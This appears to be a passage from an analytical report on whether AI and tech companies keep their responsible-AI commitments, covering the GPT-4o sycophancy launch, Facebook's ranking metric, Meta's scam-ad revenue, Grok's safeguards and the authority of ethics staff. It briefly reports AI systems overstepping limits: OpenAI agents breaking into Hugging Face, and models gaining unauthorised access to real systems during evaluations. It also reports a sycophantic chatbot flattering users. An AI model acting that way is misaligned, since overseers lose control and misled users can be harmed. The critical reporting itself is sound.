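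The new version then did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Some employees had asked why usage mattered when OpenAI began tracking it in early 2023, but by the time of the test, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

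OpenAI wrote that some staff who tried the model by hand found its behaviour slightly "off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning. Either way, its release process contained no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers could therefore offer only their impressions, and OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics. The company's post-mortem does not name the person who made the decision.

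OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Monday the company was restoring a version from late March. This only partly solved the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

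OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its release rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI had mainly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. The company promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers. These changes bring the Model Spec closer to being a condition of release. But OpenAI did not publish a limit for sycophancy or name anyone who may enforce one, so a worried tester would still have to persuade someone to block a launch.

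OpenAI also kept its growth measure. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which was less validating. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to returning users by saying it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", which must be true of many users. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but under a target for daily users, they count as successes whether or not ChatGPT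 made them unhappy.

The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of them. The March version and the way people used the chatbot may matter more. A review limited to whether to withdraw HH would have missed both.

### Facebook's ranking change

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, had an earlier and longer argument of this kind. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being and predicted that users would spend less time on the site.

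Zuckerberg seemed willing to accept that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result. At the end of the month, Fortune (2018) reported that recent changes had cut time on the platform by roughly 5 per cent, and Nieman Lab quoted Zuckerberg as putting the reduction at 50 million hours a day. But internal documents revealed a further motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

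To put the value into practice, Facebook created an internal points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A comment earned points whether it thanked the author or insulted him. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed listing things that white people say drew 16,000 comments. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race.

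BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that its ranking did not reward meaningful interactions. Facebook's data scientists agreed that the ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In an internal report of April 2019, researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. The ranking also had benefits, as users found posts from close contacts more meaningful and those posts were more trustworthy, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

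The ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares. The data scientists found a partial remedy in reducing this weight for civic and health topics, which limited false content in early tests. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other topics. After meeting Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to a test but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

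Facebook introduced MSI as a measure of healthier use of the site. Two years later, a proposal to make the site healthier could fail because it lowered MSI. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, because staff were improving a measure that no longer tracked its purpose. Introducing MSI also slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

Pay is a less certain explanation for the decision. Frances Haugen, a former employee who had given internal documents to Congress, told senators that staff bonuses depended on MSI. In CNN's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), she presents this as the best theory she and a *Journal* reporter had found for Zuckerberg's choice, but "just our interpretation". Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a "decision-point meeting" (BBC News, 2021) with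 senior executives. Zuckerberg has also disputed claims about how the company rewards its staff, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*.

Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, later supported Haugen's general point in his *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) to the Senate. He describes working on Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods, and says that product teams refused even to stop people from messaging strangers with a single click because they feared any fall in engagement, "the metric largely determining success and bonuses". His account concerns a different product, so it makes Haugen's theory more plausible without confirming it.

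Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, accused the *Journal* of "cherry-picking" from leaked material. Clegg (2021) argues in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that a company can take research seriously without acting on every idea its researchers raise, because the drawbacks of some proposals outweigh their benefits. This is true in general, but the drawback that Stepanov recorded as the one that would have stopped her proposal was a fall in MSI. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. A vice president explained that for such topics the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, much as the data scientists had been arguing for more than two years.

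### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

Meta's rules ban advertisements for scams, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, says that the company fights them "aggressively". In late 2025, Reuters published articles on internal documents that complicate this claim. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize and appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its revenue for that year, or $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

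Meta did not lack specific rules. The documents contain several numerical limits.

| Decision | Limit in the documents |
|---|---|
| Ban an advertiser automatically | The system must be at least 95% certain of fraud |
| Block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud | At least eight flags |
| Block a "High Value Account" | Some collected more than 500 strikes and stayed |
| Revenue that the vetting team's actions could cost in early 2025 | 0.15% of the company's total, about $135 million |

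The 95 per cent threshold implies a judgement about whose losses matter. If a company could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, the threshold would make sense if it considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone (0.95 divided by 0.05). Meta also charged suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions, which made scams less profitable but brought in more money from each scam ad that still ran. Stone said that in tests these "penalty bids" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

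The $135 million revenue limit was small compared with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. If removing these advertisements had cost Meta all the revenue from them, the team could have removed only about 4 per cent before reaching the limit. The true cost per advertisement is probably lower, because another advertiser can take the space, but the limit also included honest advertisements that the team removed by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the responsible manager wrote. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

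In April 2024, Meta's safety staff warned the leaders of its safety operations about growing harm from Chinese advertisers. About 19 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. The difference of ten percentage points equals about $1.8 billion on annual Chinese sales of $18.4 billion.

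After what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back at 16 per cent. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

The rise and fall of this share suggests that Meta knew how to reduce the problem and that the problem returned when the effort stopped. Fraudsters might also have changed their plans in those months. But in May 2025, when one employee asked whether Meta would punish large Chinese partners whose accounts ran banned advertisements, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

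Zuckerberg had also heard a broader plan in October 2024, which executives described as moderate. They aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

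This case fits poorly with the view that leaders mainly need to agree clear norms, because Meta's limits were clear enough for staff to apply and still protected revenue. The structural view fits better, because Meta had compared its income from scams with the likely fines. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, less than a third of what the riskiest advertisements earned in half a year. According to one document, leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

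The expected fines may have been too low. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion over a different matter, after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal (Compton, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*, 2026).

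A day after that order, Rhode Island sued Meta over scam advertisements. In *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the state's allegation that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped the scammers. A Reuters reporter had earlier placed fake investment advertisements as a test, and Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI.

Meta has described its commitment to users more narrowly in court. In another case, it argued that its terms of service "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No reasonable customer expects perfection, but the documents raise the separate question of whether Meta left up advertisements that it believed were probably fraudulent.

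### Grok and "user active seconds"

Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was at the centre of a scandal over sexualised images. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits sexualising or exploiting children, as Ashraf (2026) notes in *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards*. Musk had called eliminating child sexual exploitation his "priority #1", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*.

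In meetings at xAI, Elon Musk championed "user active seconds", a new measure that tracked in fine detail how long people spent with Grok. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* describes how he pressed staff to make the chatbot more popular. The Independent summarises the *Post*'s central allegation as being that xAI, under pressure from Musk, cut its safeguards against sexual material and trained Grok to hold lewd conversations.

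According to heise online's *Media report*, safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI had only two or three people working on AI safety. Sexual content for adults did not itself break the rule on children, but the safety teams had foreseen that it would be hard to limit the tools to adult content.

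Orain (2026) put the result at more than three million sexualised images in eleven days (about 190 a minute), including some 23,000 that depicted children. The public explanation included a post generated by Grok, which cited "lapses in safeguards" and said they would be fixed urgently. The apology did not say which executive had removed a safeguard or who would restore it.

Much of this account rests on unnamed insiders, and xAI has not published a post-mortem like OpenAI's. If the insiders are right, Musk wanted more of the material that worried his staff, whereas the managers behind the GPT-4o launch trusted a flawed measure and reversed their decision within days. Musk seems to have been more committed to increasing user active seconds than to responsible AI, and leaders can strengthen a responsible AI programme only if they are committed to it.

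### What a collection of failures can prove

Reporters and lawyers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often AI companies ignore their own staff. Suppose a company's testers object to 50 updates in a year. Managers hold back 30 and release 20, and two of the 20 cause a scandal. Reporters investigate both and find an ignored warning each time. Their readers will not learn that managers followed the testers' advice in 30 of the 50 cases, or that 18 of the ignored warnings led to no visible harm.

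Scandals can also give too favourable a picture, because a failure becomes a scandal only through a leak, a lawsuit or visible harm. Flattery is obvious to anyone who opens ChatGPT, but people wrongly rejected by the fictitious lender's model may never find out. The worst cases may therefore be missing from the record, and nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

Failures alone cannot show that growth targets caused them, because almost every company has such targets, including companies whose launches go well. A researcher would need to compare similar teams under stronger and weaker targets, or follow one team before and after its target changed. The Wells Fargo case comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because the bank abolished its sales goals.

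Documented failures can disprove general claims. Stepanov's meeting with Zuckerberg, for example, is evidence against the claim that executives would act on a problem if someone told them about it. Internal messages are especially useful because employees wrote down their reasons before they had to defend their decisions in public. However, whoever leaks the messages decides which ones the public sees.

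Cases can also disprove the claim that companies never give up money for a stated commitment. People looking for scandals will rarely find these counterexamples, so finding them takes a separate search.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's growth targets and stated values conflicted in early 2026, when it sought assurances that the US military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Anthropic's commitment was narrow. The military was reportedly already using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran (Fortune, 2026).

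Revenue was at stake for Anthropic. After the company held to its position, the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies from countries it considers adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that federal agencies began to move their AI work to other providers. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a six-month phase-out and said defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Most legal experts disagreed with him about the law, and Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

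Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a court filing that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone, and that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions" across the whole business, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic wanted a judge to act quickly, so it had a reason to stress how bad things could get in these forecasts. It sued to have the designation removed, which means it accepted the risk of losing the customer but not the further penalty.

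Courts have disagreed about the designations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a California court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

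Structural critics might reply that Anthropic could afford to keep its principles. A loss of $900 million in defence work would equal only about 5 per cent of its sales in the third quarter of 2026. Executives could not have known this in March, when Rao was warning of far larger losses. The refusal may also have had commercial benefits. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* mentions support from the technology industry, and some employees and customers may have admired the refusal. Nobody outside the company can say how much these considerations influenced the decision.

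Anthropic's commitment was probably easier to keep because it named two uses, so staff and the public could tell whether the company kept it. OpenAI's managers could release HH while sincerely believing that their values required a warm, popular chatbot. Anthropic's decision also lay with its executives, who could refuse a customer without permission, while the testers who disliked HH could not block a launch.

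## Whether responsible AI staff have gained authority

Responsible AI staff have authority only if they can get a release changed or stopped when the person in charge of the launch disagrees, which OpenAI's testers could not do. A company can hire more of these staff, give them better titles and send them more models to review without giving them that power.

### More staff, but still low priority

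The broadest evidence is in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review of 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In studies before 2023, staff mostly improvised. Teams tested for fairness after a public incident, or because a colleague had brought it up in "water cooler conversations". Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Later studies more often describe dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts, routine fairness tests and steering committees. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

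Awareness has grown too. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Many other comparisons over time are weaker evidence of change because they involve different people at each date.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and often have to fit their tests into product developers' timetables. Leaders tend to push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch.

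Newer studies still report this complaint. Of the papers the reviewers found, 107 date from 2023 or later and 54 are earlier. Even if all 54 earlier papers reported the complaint, at least 66 of the newer ones (62 per cent) must have reported it too. However, some of those papers rely on older interviews, as Varanasi and Goyal's "hodgepodge" study does.

The number of papers reporting a finding does not show how many companies it applies to. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI may be unusually frustrated or keen. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much evidence of how practitioners explain their situation but little of what would happen if a company changed it.

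Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft benefits if readers believe that the industry has become more professional, so the findings about progress warrant slightly more caution than the complaint about priority, which does not benefit Microsoft.

New jobs and committees can also exist for show. The reviewers cite Edelman's research on employers who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up professional human resources departments, whose procedures could become detached from real reform. The reviewers suspect something similar may already be happening in responsible AI.

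### How persuasion takes the place of authority

Ali and colleagues give the most detailed account of why responsible AI staff can be busy and welcome but still have little authority. They interviewed 25 people, identified by pseudonyms, four of whom worked in machine learning but had no responsible AI role. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. One of the study's four researchers worked at Google.

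The staff interviewed met little open hostility. They struggled because product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often came to them only after training a model. By then, any serious recommendation meant a delay, which the staff could not insist on. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large technology company, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

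Siva, a director outside the ethics team, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Metrics made persuasion harder. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to show that leaving the product alone would cost the company more than slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong.

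Suppose slowing a feature would cost a company $1 million in lost use, while leaving it alone carries a 5 per cent chance of a $30 million lawsuit. The expected loss from doing nothing is $1.5 million, so slowing the feature makes sense even if the company cares only about money. Managers can estimate the $1 million from an A/B test, but nobody can prove the 5 per cent. A sceptical manager who puts the chance at 3 per cent gets an expected loss of $900,000 and leaves the feature as it is.

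Some product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, had not found this, although the heart-disease model that Hossain and colleagues adjusted did lose two percentage points of accuracy. When staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score they had to reach. Often there was no clear answer, and without a norm of responsible use, even willing engineers did not know when they had done enough.

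So responsible AI staff learned to persuade their colleagues. Dave found out in advance who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. That argument works when a harm also makes the product worse, as when a speech recogniser fails for some accents, but it is much less useful when the product makes money because of the harm.

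Staff also spent more effort on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it probably means the least careful teams get the least scrutiny.

Frequent reorganisations then undid some of the work. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his team had already tried. Reorganisations are especially damaging for staff whose influence rests on personal relationships, because they have to start again with each new manager, whereas a written right to delay a launch would remain in place.

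Those who kept objecting took a personal risk. Dave left a job in which he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, or even become a whistle-blower, without protection. He said staff in that position were often too junior to make those decisions. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who may also feel a stronger duty to speak up because they have experienced discrimination.

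*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, complicates that last point. Marginalised respondents, including women, people of colour and disabled people, reported ethical concerns more often but also felt more able to address them. However, 62 respondents were white men from the Global North and 61 were Black women from the Global South. These two groups made up 57 per cent of the sample, so differences of race and sex overlap heavily with differences between countries and employers. Feeling able to address concerns also does not mean that respondents were safe after doing so.

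### Why ethics washing is too simple an explanation

Ali and colleagues found that advice from responsible AI staff sometimes changed products, especially when staff joined a project at the design stage, which suggests that companies had not hired them only for show. A minority of interviewees described controls stronger than advice. At their companies, every product began with a mandatory impact assessment, and a committee had to approve any use marked as sensitive in the assessment.

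Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, thought that leaders must have supported the work somewhat, or her team would not have existed. But they had not given the team enough resources or the authority to require changes before a launch. Ali and colleagues therefore call ethics washing too simple an interpretation, though they also suggest that the lack of authority may mean that leaders intended the role to be symbolic.

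They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams, with less encouraging results. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six people are far too few for an estimate, but a team can hardly influence a product manager's launches if the manager has never heard of it.

This evidence suggests inconsistency more than deception. The same concern might change one product and have no effect on the next, depending on who was on the team, whether the responsible AI employee knew any of them and how close the launch was.

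### Four teams, 2020 to 2024

The best-known conflicts over authority happened at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company explained itself differently.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

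Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Her team had now lost both its leaders. Google put Marian Croak, an executive, in charge of its responsible AI research and announced a few months later that it would double the staff to 200.

In 2021, Twitter's ethics team tested the algorithm that cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that it slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. In response, Twitter largely stopped using the algorithm. In November 2022, a week after buying the company, Elon Musk dismissed about half of the workforce, including almost all of the ethics team. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. He gave no sign that anyone else would take over the team's work.

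Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left roughly seven, and Microsoft laid them off in early 2023. The newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, had a recording of the meeting about the reorganisation. In it, a vice president, John Montgomery, described heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He also said that the team's work would continue in product teams.

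Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. These figures support the claim that the work continued, but they do not show whether any of these employees could delay a launch.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the members more closely into its other research. Sam Altman agreed that the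 company had a lot more to do.

Unnamed people told Fortune that month that the team never received its promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units at that point and later grew to 400, the 20 units it owed the team would be only 5 per cent of the total. The announcement also set no yearly amounts, so the team could not show that OpenAI had missed a deadline.

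### The departures of 2026

David Robinson's departure is the most relevant recent one because he held a senior responsible AI role. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models.

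Robinson had written some of OpenAI's rules himself. When he resigned, he argued in *The Atlantic* that the problem went deeper than any particular rule. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His criticism suggests that clear norms are not enough, though he described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices.

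His main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, whose operators cannot rely on meltdowns to learn how to prevent them.

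OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) also reports the company's claim that it slows down when needed. That claim has some support. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer after their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. So somebody at each company can stop work, but these pauses came after a failure, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising.

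The day before his essay appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. According to 爱范儿, the company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but thought OpenAI should say what kind of information justified such a serious step. Google had given a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell, and outsiders cannot check either company's account. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the OpenAI dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

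Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, but it is less informative about the authority of responsible AI staff. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His forecast deserves to be taken seriously because he knows the work, but it does not describe managers overruling a reviewer.

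Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He is therefore a poor example of what some readers of Robinson's essay suspected, that people discover their conscience only after making their money.

Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He evidently feels free to say this under his own name, but that does not show whether he could stop a model.

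Anthropic recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But it has removed a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A safety researcher could have invoked that pledge when arguing about a particular model. A general preference for safety is harder for her to invoke, because her managers can deny that safety and speed are in tension.

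Resignations are uneven evidence of how much authority responsible AI staff have. Employees who stop a dangerous release and stay in their jobs seldom write publicly about it, and confidentiality agreements may keep unhappier colleagues quiet. If many people follow Yoshua Bengio's call to leave the leading companies, resignations will also become weaker evidence of how a particular employer treated its staff. Better evidence is scarce because researchers have hardly studied these companies from the inside. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places where such research is most needed.

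### Lost authority or moved work

When a company closes a central responsible AI team, critics usually assume that it has given up on the work, while the company often says that the work has moved into product teams. The company's account can be true, and the move can even help. Staff in Ali and colleagues' study were most successful when they joined a project early, and someone who works with the engineers every day is unlikely to be brought in too late.

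But the move can also make a reviewer less independent. If the fictitious lender puts its salaried reviewer on the product team and gives her the same bonus for shipping as the engineer, she has the same incentive to hurry. Even on a fixed salary, she may hesitate to delay a launch if the product manager writes her appraisal.

Microsoft has the strongest claim to have moved its responsible AI work elsewhere, since it kept a central office and could say how many people were involved. Twitter has the weakest, because Musk cut the team to save money and named no replacement for it. If the Superalignment team could not get the computing power the company had publicly promised, it had little authority to lose when OpenAI dissolved it. A weak team may achieve less than its members hope, so closing it may change less than the headlines suggest.

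Suppose a lender has a central team that reviews 100 models a year, and then moves the reviewers into product teams. Finding out what the move changed would require records of decisions from before and after it.

| | Central team | Reviewers in product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Formal objections | 20 | 10 |
| Releases changed or stopped after an objection | 8 | 9 |
| Share of objections that led to a change | 40% | 90% |

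These figures could appear either because reviewers now solved most problems during design and objected only to the few that remained, or because they had learned to object only when the product manager already agreed with them. The lender would probably announce that reviewers had become more than twice as effective, which might be true in the first case but not in the second.

An independent audit could distinguish between these explanations. Each year, an auditor from outside the product teams would run the same tests on 50 randomly chosen released models. If 10 of the 50 had serious faults before the move and 4 had them afterwards, the reviewers were probably catching more faults. If the number rose to 15, they were probably raising fewer objections. The lender would also have to check that its models had not become easier or harder to get right in the meantime.

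If a company's reviewers never stop anything, the same audit would help show why. The reviewers may be powerless, or product managers may take them seriously enough to fix every problem before the review. A veto, which some people want reviewers to have, could prompt such fixes even if no one ever used it.

Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This figure doesn't show how often companies ignore advice, because it counts an auditor whose clients ignored one recommendation in 50 the same as one whose clients ignored all 50. It would be more useful to know what share of serious objections a company overrode, who overrode them, and whether their bonuses depended on the launch.

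Large companies probably hold much of this information already, in launch approvals, review forms and personnel files. They could publish totals without naming a product or an employee. So far, most of the public information has come from company headcounts and resignation letters.

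## Whether affected people, outside boards and regulators change decisions

Responsible AI staff who cannot delay a launch may still get the changes they want if someone outside the company can delay it. At the fictitious lender, the reviewer who worries about the seven-point gap has only her own judgement to justify delaying the launch. She would be harder to overrule if rejected applicants, an outside board or a regulator wanted the same limit.

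Outsiders also matter to the limit itself, because everyone who would normally agree on it at the lender earns a living from loans.

### Whose values a norm reflects

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) examined whether people who build AI want the same things from it as the public. They surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They excluded participants who failed attention checks, which left 516, 607 and 140 in the three groups.

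Participants picked the five most important values from a list of 12. In the census-matched group, 76 per cent picked safety, and more than 60 per cent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. But in particular situations, practitioners on average rated the values less important than the public did.

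If practitioners favour fairness more than the public does, a company with an unfair model cannot easily blame its engineers' priorities. However, 156 of the 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted people who already cared about ethics. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal (52 per cent compared with 26 per cent), and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27 per cent of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness.

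In one situation, which closely resembled the lender's, a bank uses AI to predict who will repay a loan and automatically rejects thousands of applicants. Across the three groups, respondents tended to rank fairness above performance for this system, but the reverse for a medical one. Most also ranked privacy above fairness, although the lender needs to know applicants' sex to measure the gap.

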